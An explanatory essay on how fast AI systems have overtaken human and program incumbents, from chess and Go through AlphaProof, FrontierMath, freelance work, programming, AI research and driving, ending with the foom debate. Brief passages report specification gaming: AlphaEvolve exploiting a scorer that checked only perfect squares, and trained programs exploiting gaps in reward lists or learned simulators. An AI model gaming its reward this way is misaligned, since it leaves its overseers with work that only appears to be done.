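An evaluator has to be fast, because the loop runs it on every candidate. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), which concerns the theoretical limit for very large matrices, each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU. At that rate, a thousand candidates would take about 5,000 GPU-hours. The researchers rechecked the final result in exact fractions, because rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic might have made it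 look slightly better than it was.

The score also has to test everything that matters. In an example from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a construction that worked for every whole number n, but scored it only when n was a perfect square, such as 4, 9 or 16. A general solution therefore scored no higher than one that worked only for perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. The one the researchers examined was also optimal for some other values of n, but not all.

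### AlphaProof

Mathematical proofs can be scored with unusual reliability if they are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every logical step is valid. DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

AlphaProof resembles AlphaZero. Its position is the list of facts and goals in an unfinished proof, and its moves are tactics, which are short commands that advance the proof. A network generates tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search tests the tactics in Lean. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the system must prove all of them, and the value of the position depends on the part with the longest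 proof.

A prover needs many different problems to practise on, whereas chess games all begin from the same position. People had written very few problems in Lean, so AlphaProof's team used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and even a wrong translation is a valid statement that can usually be proved or disproved.

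AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 1.9 million device-hours. That is nearly 100 times as many device-hours as AlphaZero needed to pass Stockfish, and the chips were much faster. AlphaProof could also train further on a single hard problem by generating variants of it and learning to prove those first. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 28% with two TPU-minutes per problem and 56% with 500 TPU-days of extra training per problem. The best rival program in the comparison solved 5%.

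By the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof had clearly overtaken the best earlier theorem provers, but not the best students. It solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and another DeepMind system solved a geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days, far longer than contestants get.

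General-purpose models overtook it within a year. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the Olympiad, enough for gold. They worked within the contestants' time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean could not check, so human graders marked them.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The clearest record of how fast general models improved is FrontierMath, a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Tier 4 is its hardest part. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, often after several weeks of research, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI had warned that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

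Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a benchmark in which each problem has a definite answer, such as a large whole number. A model can reason and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and none for an incorrect one.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19%. Scores rose much faster in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at about 75%, and henry gives the later scores.

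| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Part of the jump between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 came from repairs to the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A model that answered everything correctly might therefore have lost points on as many as 19 problems in the original version. henry adds that Epoch AI used two AI models to flag suspicious problems before mathematicians reviewed them.

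The corrected test has 43 problems, 41 of them private. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of those 41, including the one problem that no model had solved before.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro's results don't suggest that this gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. Over two runs, the model solved 5 of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see (25%) and only 3 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also scored above 90%.

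A more serious weakness is that the scorer checks only the final answer. Some early solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, told Epoch AI that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

All the models in the table are general-purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents Astra as a model for computer use, software development and professional work as well as science. Tier 4 has no separate training time, like AlphaZero's four hours, because the same training also taught the model everything else it can do. The project time is just as hard to define, but the test was almost completely solved only 14 months after its release.

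### From known answers to open problems

A test with known answers can't measure whether AI goes beyond what mathematicians already know. Epoch AI has tried two ways to score problems that nobody has solved. One, described in *About FrontierMath*, is a collection restricted to problems whose solutions a computer can verify. For example, a person may need years to find a graph with some unusual property, but a program can check it in seconds. However, most open problems ask for a general proof instead, and the checking programs can be wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Epoch AI withdrew two of the collection's problems in July 2026 because their checkers were likely to miss correct solutions.

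Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean instead. They chose 68 difficult conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none. GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed Tier 4, which is an easier test. These scores may understate the models' ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

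Progress since then has been fast. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model, 63% of them full solutions. On average, each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000.

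Specialised training like AlphaProof's no longer seems necessary. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problem statements for a few hundred dollars each. They repeated those successes with a basic program in which a language model wrote proofs and Lean checked them, although it cost more on the hardest problems.

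Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. One of the nine statements concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the program disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and that a third version remains open. Both proofs were correct, so someone who knew the problem had to decide which of them answered Erdős's question.

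### Compute, data or the scorer

| System | Incumbent | Training data | Training compute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Academic prediction methods | About 170,000 laboratory structures, plus genetic sequences | 17,000 device-hours | Data |
| GraphCast | ECMWF's physics-based forecast | 39 years of reconstructed weather | 21,500 device-hours | Data |
| AlphaEvolve | Best published algorithms | None specific to the task | Not published | Compute and the scorer |
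| AlphaProof | Earlier proof programs | 80 million translated problems | 1.9 million device-hours | Compute |
| General models on Tier 4 | The mathematicians who wrote the problems | General training data | Not published | The scorer, by the end |

AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast each used about as many device-hours as AlphaZero used to overtake Stockfish, an amount many companies could have afforded. They also needed records of laboratory protein structures and past weather, which more computation could not have supplied. Nobody could have built these systems in 1990, when too little of this data existed. But both sets of records were public, so the incumbents' developers had them too, and the data doesn't explain why DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 before any university did. The most likely reason is a better network design, and the speed with which Baker's team produced a similar program supports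 this.

AlphaProof could generate its own training experience once it had enough problems, so compute was the main constraint. Hubert and colleagues think training on this scale is beyond most academic groups. In matrix multiplication, compute limits how many programs the search can try, but exact scoring also helps rivals, because anyone can check a published method in moments and use it as a starting point. Kauers and Moosbauer improved on AlphaTensor this way within a week.

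Scoring became the limiting factor on Tier 4, first because many answers in the key were wrong and then because the models had no problems left to solve. Lean can check a proof without an answer key, so mathematicians can give models any problem they can state precisely, including ones they can't solve themselves. Protein scientists can't add test cases this way, because each one requires a new laboratory measurement.

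## Whether rapid leads carry over to open-ended work

An insurance company that wanted a program to handle claims better than its staff could not use AlphaZero's trained networks, which are useless outside their own games. A modern language model, by contrast, can do many kinds of work. The company could try AlphaZero's training method, which has spread to other tasks, though mostly ones that can be scored automatically. AlphaZero's speed of learning has carried over least. In open-ended work, AI systems have taken years to get near human professionals, and in most of it they have not passed them.

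### The trained system

AlphaZero's chess network cannot process a shogi position or an insurance claim. Language models transfer much better, because people can describe almost any office task to them in words. During pretraining, they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and in doing so they learn facts, programming languages and common ways of solving problems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solves research-level maths problems, writes software and operates a computer. A company can use such a model without training it for its own task, but it still has to find out how well the model does that task.

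### How real work breaks the conditions for fast learning

AlphaZero's method depends on exact rules, correct results and practice that is easy to repeat. An insurer that tried to train a claims program from scratch this way would have trouble with all three, starting with how to define a correct result. The insurer wants to pay valid claims, refuse fraudulent ones, obey the law, keep its customers and spend little, but nobody has written down how many customers it should be willing to lose to prevent one fraud. If it rewards the program for paying out less, the program will learn to refuse valid claims. A longer list of measures helps, but a program in training tends to exploit whatever the list leaves out, as happened when AlphaEvolve's scorer tested only perfect squares.

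The insurer also has no simulator. Like the financial trader in Tesauro's example, it has only records of past decisions and can't rerun them with different choices. It could use the records to build a model of its customers, but a program that trains against the model will also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. MuZero also trained with a learned model, but it could keep checking that model against real games.

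Some results take years to appear. A customer who feels cheated may leave at the next renewal or sue two years later, and by then the company has made several other decisions that might be to blame. The rules of chess stayed the same throughout AlphaZero's training, but in insurance, repair costs rise, the law changes and fraudsters learn which false claims the program accepts. Slow feedback makes these changes harder to deal with, because by the time a lawsuit shows that a decision was wrong, claims of that kind may no longer be typical.

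AlphaZero began with random moves, and its millions of bad games harmed nobody. An insurer can't train a program this way on real claims, because random decisions would harm the people making them. It can let the program advise staff or handle only small claims, but the program then encounters fewer kinds of situation and learns less from them.

Few jobs are entirely open-ended. Checking the arithmetic on an invoice and making software run faster without changing its output are both closed tasks. A company can separate out such tasks and automate them first, which may be worth a lot even if the rest of the job is hard to automate.

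### How long 20 million trials would take

AlphaZero played roughly 20 million games of chess before it passed Stockfish. With 5,000 chips playing for four hours, that is 3.6 seconds of one chip's time per game. For another task, the time needed for the same number of trials is:

total time = number of trials × length of one trial / number of trials running at once

The table assumes 1,000 trials running at once.

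| Length of one trial | Example | Time for 20 million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | A self-play game of chess, in chip time | 20 hours |
| 1 minute | A short software test | 14 days |
| 1 hour | A small computer experiment | 2.3 years |
| 1 day | A quick laboratory experiment | 55 years |
| 3 months | A change in a firm's prices | 5,000 years |

Running more trials in parallel shortens these times. With 55,000 laboratories, the day-long experiments would take about a year. But a learner needs the results of one round before it can plan the next, so a thousand successive rounds of day-long trials take almost three years, however many trials run in each round.

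But nobody would train a system from scratch. A new claims handler learns the job in months because they can already read and know what a car is and why people lie about accidents. A pretrained language model has a similar head start, so it may need far fewer than 20 million trials. Its head start is smaller in work that people seldom describe in writing, such as judging which customers will carry out a threat to leave.

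### Self-play for language models

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to models that already had this head start. The same model makes up small programming problems and then tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers.

Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3. Given the input 5, the model has to predict the output, 13. Given the output 13, the model has to find an input that produces it. In the version that looks hardest, the model sees several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

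As solver, the model earns a reward for a correct answer. As proposer, its reward depends on *s*, the share of several attempts at the problem that succeed:

- reward = 1 − s, if some attempts succeed and others fail
- reward = 0, if all of them succeed or all of them fail

A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.75, while one that it always solves receives zero. The proposed problems should therefore get harder as the solver improves, much as an opponent gets stronger in ordinary self-play.

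The team trained several models this way and tested them on standard sets of programming and maths problems, none of which were in the training data for this stage. The table shows the models' average scores before and after this training.

| Starting model | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
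| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The gains in maths are surprising because the models had practised only on code. Comparable models that other groups trained on human-chosen programming problems improved by an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

How much the models learned is less clear. Self-play raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from an average of 39.8 across the two subjects to 46.8. That is about level with the 46.7 averaged by the version that Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, trained further to follow instructions. Models trained on large collections of maths problems still did better in maths, with a best average of 45.8. Llama could hardly do any of the maths to begin with, and its small gains also suggest that self-play works mainly by strengthening abilities a model already has.

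These models used few trials compared with AlphaZero. Each training step used 384 of the model's own proposals and answers, so 200 steps used about 77,000. Measuring the difficulty of the problems took extra attempts, which could make the total several times larger. Even 500,000 day-long trials, run 1,000 at a time, would take 500 days instead of 55 years. However, these models improved by a few points on tests where others were already better, whereas AlphaZero went from random play to the top of its field.

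*SPIRAL* (2025) used games instead of code. A small Qwen model played tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against itself. Practising only the poker game raised its average scores in maths and general reasoning by about eight points, more than imitating 25,000 expert games did. One plausible reason is that poker bets and maths problems can both require working through the possible cases and weighing each by its probability.

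A reward for winning a game doesn't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work only in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) therefore adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to carry over to other tasks. The paper reports improvements in maths, general reasoning and programming, with particularly large gains in competition maths.

A developer who wants a model to be better at maths could train it on maths directly, so the benefit of games has to be measured against that alternative. *GameSmith* (2026) trains models on a large collection of artificially generated games and compares this with training on ordinary reasoning problems at the same budget. It also includes a control that keeps the games but removes the reasoning, to check whether the models mostly learn how to present an answer.

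Nearly all of this transfer is from one closed task to another. Python can check the training problems in *Absolute Zero*, and the maths tests have an answer key. These experiments don't test whether practice at such problems also makes a model a better negotiator or manager. Zhao's team excluded programs whose output varies from run to run, because they are harder to check, but in most jobs the same action can easily have different results.

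### Freelance projects and office tasks

The best-known test of open-ended work is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including product designs, architectural drawings, animated videos and data analysis. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

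Those thirteen months are calendar time and cover several generations of models, so AlphaZero's four hours are the wrong comparison. It is fairer to compare them with the project time in Go, where one to three years of work went into AlphaGo, depending on the starting point. Measured that way, open-ended work is not obviously slower. But work on language models had begun years before October 2025, and the freelancers are still ahead, since Fable's work was worse than theirs in most of the projects. (A second freelancer wouldn't match the first every time either, so a score well below 100% could count as overtaking.)

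The gap between closed and open-ended tasks is clearest within a single model. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath but about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's table. Few freelancers could solve even one Tier 4 problem. A high score on a test with an answer key is therefore poor evidence that a model can make a video from a client's brief.

However, laboratories did not have to run a separate project for each kind of freelance work. AlphaZero's chess training did not make it better at Go, but a better general model may improve at animation and data analysis at the same time. If that continues, AI could overtake the incumbents in many occupations within a short period, even though each one would take longer than chess did.

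In a similar test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI models do tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the same standards as human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Work that met most of the requirements could still be unusable, since a chart can have the right title, colours and labels but show the wrong numbers. Epoch AI tested newer models in November 2026, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard for an employee.

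AI improved faster at games over the same period. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best general models went from struggling with Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their games at its basic difficulty. In the same newsletter, they answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could do Epoch's work.

Hong and her colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in practical use. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models with a particular benchmark in mind. Many benchmarks are also designed to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems, but its projects come with complete instructions, whereas freelancers often have to find out what the client wants, and find out again when the client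 changes their mind.

### Programming

Programming should be one of the easier kinds of work to automate because a computer can run and test the code, though passing the tests is only part of the job. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a change to an open-source project is good enough for its maintainers to accept. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

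Extra test-time compute also helps less reliably in open-ended work than in Go, where more search improves even a superhuman program. In FrontierCode, Fable's maximum effort setting raised the average cost of a task to $44.70 but scored lower than the next setting down. A Go program can work out exactly how each move changes the board, but a model working longer on a programming task has no equally good way to tell whether the project's maintainers will like the result.

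The effect on finished software is smaller still. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study.

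The likely reason is that someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. For a rough illustration, suppose that both kinds are equally important. Let A be the amount of coding and H the amount of human deciding and reviewing, with each starting at 1. The standard formula is then:

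output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If coding rises by 180%, A is 2.8 and output rises by 24%, to 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26% if the human work stayed the same, so a further jump in coding speed would add almost nothing unless AI also took over some of the deciding and reviewing. The study dates from May 2026, and newer agents may already be doing more of that work.

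Demirer's team also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had risen moderately, but people weren't using apps any more than before. Usage is harder to increase because users' time is limited, however good the new apps are.

### AI research

AI companies have stronger models, more computing power and more motivation than most firms, so their own research should be a favourable case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help.

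The share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Coding agents' estimated success rates varied greatly by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The second rate is low even though such code can be tested automatically for speed and correctness, so automatic testing doesn't guarantee success. The task may be hard because the code has to fit into a large existing system. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand over to agents. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and less if researchers have learned to pick suitable ones.

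The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. But *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous forum comment on OpenAI's charts, pointed out that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out, while the lines of code per person had risen about eightfold. A shortage of chips could explain this, since faster coding doesn't make an experiment run faster. The agents may also have helped researchers choose better experiments, which wouldn't show up in a count of experiments.

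In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Driving

Developing an AI system can take many years when mistakes are serious, as they are in driving. Google began its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Training any one of its networks took only a tiny part of those 17 years.

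Much of the time goes into finding out whether the cars are safe. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet with no fatal crashes would still need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A thousand cars driving 200 miles a day would take nearly three and a half years to drive that far. If the company changes the software in the meantime, it also has to judge how much the earlier miles still count. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be shown sooner. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

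By that measure, Waymo has overtaken the average human driver in the places where it operates, but a system with far fewer injury crashes than people can still mishandle a roadblock that nearly any driver would understand. Simulated driving helps Waymo prepare for rare events, but a simulator can't include everything that happens on a road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

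## Whether the jumps broke earlier trends, and what forecasters inferred

Forecasters disagree about whether AlphaZero's four hours of training in chess or Waymo's 17 years in driving is the better guide to AI's future. Part of their disagreement is about the games themselves. Training time shows how fast a program learned, but forecasters also need to know how far it exceeded the field's existing trend.

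### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for lessons about AI in the history of technology, calls a jump above the earlier trend a discontinuity and measures it in years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Five years ago the record on some measure was 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year, so it should now be 610. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

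discontinuity = gain / earlier gain per year − years since the last record

The group calls a jump of at least 10 years of progress moderate and one of at least 100 years large. Of the 38 trends it examined, 12 contained a large jump that clearly broke the trend. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps, about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The jump from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning, was less than 10 years. But its contest had only two years of earlier results, which is very little data for estimating a trend.

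### AlphaZero's small jump in chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs on standard hardware for decades. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, its list contains no jump of ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was four years of progress in 2008, partly because the testers had moved some programs to a newer computer with eight times the memory. The average program gained about 120 Elo points. A strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded a large jump. The size depends on how one draws the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the same association's records and reports a jump of a bit over five years in 2007.

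AlphaZero could not appear on the list because DeepMind never released it, but in January 2018 it was about 50 points ahead of the newest Stockfish. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), put the historical growth of chess ratings at about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the trend. Even the disputed 100-point lead from its first match would put it only two years ahead.

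Some of Felten's readers objected that steady growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten replied that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by changing the scale, and that the two scales predict the same results. The choice of scale can still mislead a careless forecaster. Suppose a new program is rated 400 Elo points above the record, so that it should score ten points for every one the old leader scores against it. At 50 Elo points a year, that lead is eight years of progress. If the forecaster instead plots the ratio of their scores and extends the previous year's gain in a straight line, the lead looks like 36 years.

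Chess may also have had little room for a bigger jump. Felten cites research by Ken Regan suggesting that perfect play would have a rating of about 3,600. Stockfish was then at about 3,400, so if Regan's estimate is right, even a perfect program would have been only four years ahead of the trend. Felten expected progress to level off within a few years, but Stockfish's switch to a neural network in 2020 raised its rating by about 90 points over the previous version, so the ceiling may be higher than Regan estimated.

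### AlphaGo's larger jump in Go

In Go, whether the jump broke the earlier trend depends on which program one picks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, debated the question in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects sudden leaps. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone (one amateur rank) a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, so at that rate it was at most a year or two early.

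AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead. Christiano put it about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 program and the earlier rate at about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano subtracted at least two years to account for faster hardware during play, and a little more because matches between related programs exaggerate Elo differences. That left seven to nine years, though Christiano's final guess was about ten.

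This progress came in several steps, however. The table divides it up using Christiano's rate and DeepMind's own ratings.

| New program | Elo gain | Years of progress at the old rate | Years it took | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 1,150 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 600 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 1,120 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
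| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 330 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

AI Impacts compares each record with the one before it. No single step reaches ten years of progress, so there would be no moderate discontinuity here by that method, although there is one if 2012 is compared directly with 2017. If DeepMind had kept its earlier versions private and announced only AlphaGo Zero, the same research would have looked like a single jump of 11 years.

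Mixing rating scales can make the jump look even bigger. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s. Dividing Christiano's 3,200 points by 84 gives 38 years of progress. But Thompson's team used the European Go Federation's scale, on which neighbouring amateur ranks are 100 points apart, compared with about 230 on DeepMind's scale. The two estimates of the old trend nearly agree when converted to ranks.

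### Adjusting for hardware and effort

AlphaGo also had far more computing power than its rivals. In November 2014, leading Go programs competed on two-core laptops at one event, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs to play Fan Hui.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, examined how much of AlphaGo's strength came from its hardware. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Larger machines raised the same program from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. AlphaGo also had a large team of 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two for Facebook's competing program.

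A fair adjustment for hardware subtracts only the effect of progress beyond the earlier trend. That trend already includes some hardware progress, because Go programs had been running on faster and faster computers for decades. Larger machines don't explain the later gains, since AlphaGo Zero played on far fewer chips than the version that beat Lee Sedol.

Thompson's team measured the effect of computing power over a much longer period. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go. Variation in compute explained 88% of the variation in strength in chess but only 49% in Go, which suggests that new methods mattered more in Go. Both percentages may overstate the effect of compute, because programmers improved their methods over the same years and a simple regression can't separate the two. Thompson and colleagues point out that experiments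 in these fields have shown that more compute improves performance, but this doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from compute. Modern Stockfish needs only a 1994 home computer to match Deep Blue, so software must have contributed a lot in chess as well.

AlphaGo's victory surprised many experts, but that is weak evidence that it broke a trend. Brundage found no rigorous survey of expert opinion from before the match. Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on computer poker, had said a year before the match that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, about a year too early. Progress then slowed, so the same calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

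### From beginner to champion

Another measure of suddenness is how long programs take to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts this at about 49 years, from 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein played at roughly a beginner's level, to 2006, when Rybka's rating passed the highest human rating. Ending the period with Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall.

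Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance, from some time before 1987 until 2017, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that StarCraft programs took about 21 years to reach a high professional level. Progress was much faster in image recognition, where computers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years on the ImageNet test (AI Impacts, 2020).

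The decades in these figures include the time people spent inventing the method. AlphaGo Zero's training run, which passed through the whole human range in less than two days, began after that work was finished. An incumbent who watches the best programs each year could have decades of warning, but one who pays attention only when a program first beats a professional gets much less. In Go, 19 months passed between Fan Hui's defeat in October 2015 and that of Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

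A late start can also make progress look more sudden. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had begun 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken its program from amateur to superhuman level in one leap.

### Simple methods against accumulated skill

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about sudden progress since 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might outgrow the rest of the world within hours or a few years, which he calls "foom". Hanson expected many firms to build up AI gradually from many separate inventions, as happened in the Industrial Revolution.

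Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* counted the new program as evidence for the view that AI progress would be sudden. AlphaGo Zero's designers discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and the program became stronger. Yudkowsky concluded that accumulated human knowledge might not hold AI back for long in other fields either. He had expected the fastest gains to come from AI improving itself, but progress in Go had been very fast without that.

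Later work on Go supports his view of the value of human knowledge. KataGo's Go-specific features reduced its training compute by a factor of only about 2.6, while two earlier changes to AlphaGo's network design had added about 1,200 Elo points.

Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple tools that are superhuman at one thing, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data with linear regression. AlphaGo Zero was another very good tool of this kind, but people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of tools. An AI that could replace workers across the economy would need a range of skills more like a nation's than a single product's. Hanson wrote that at the past average rate of progress across all those skills, human-level AI might take centuries.

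Yudkowsky answered the objection that Go is a closed task by pointing out that people also had the complete rules, yet needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. By his argument, anyone who thinks the world outside Go is much safer from fast learning has to assume that it contains facts a machine can't learn quickly, even though people learn them from one another.

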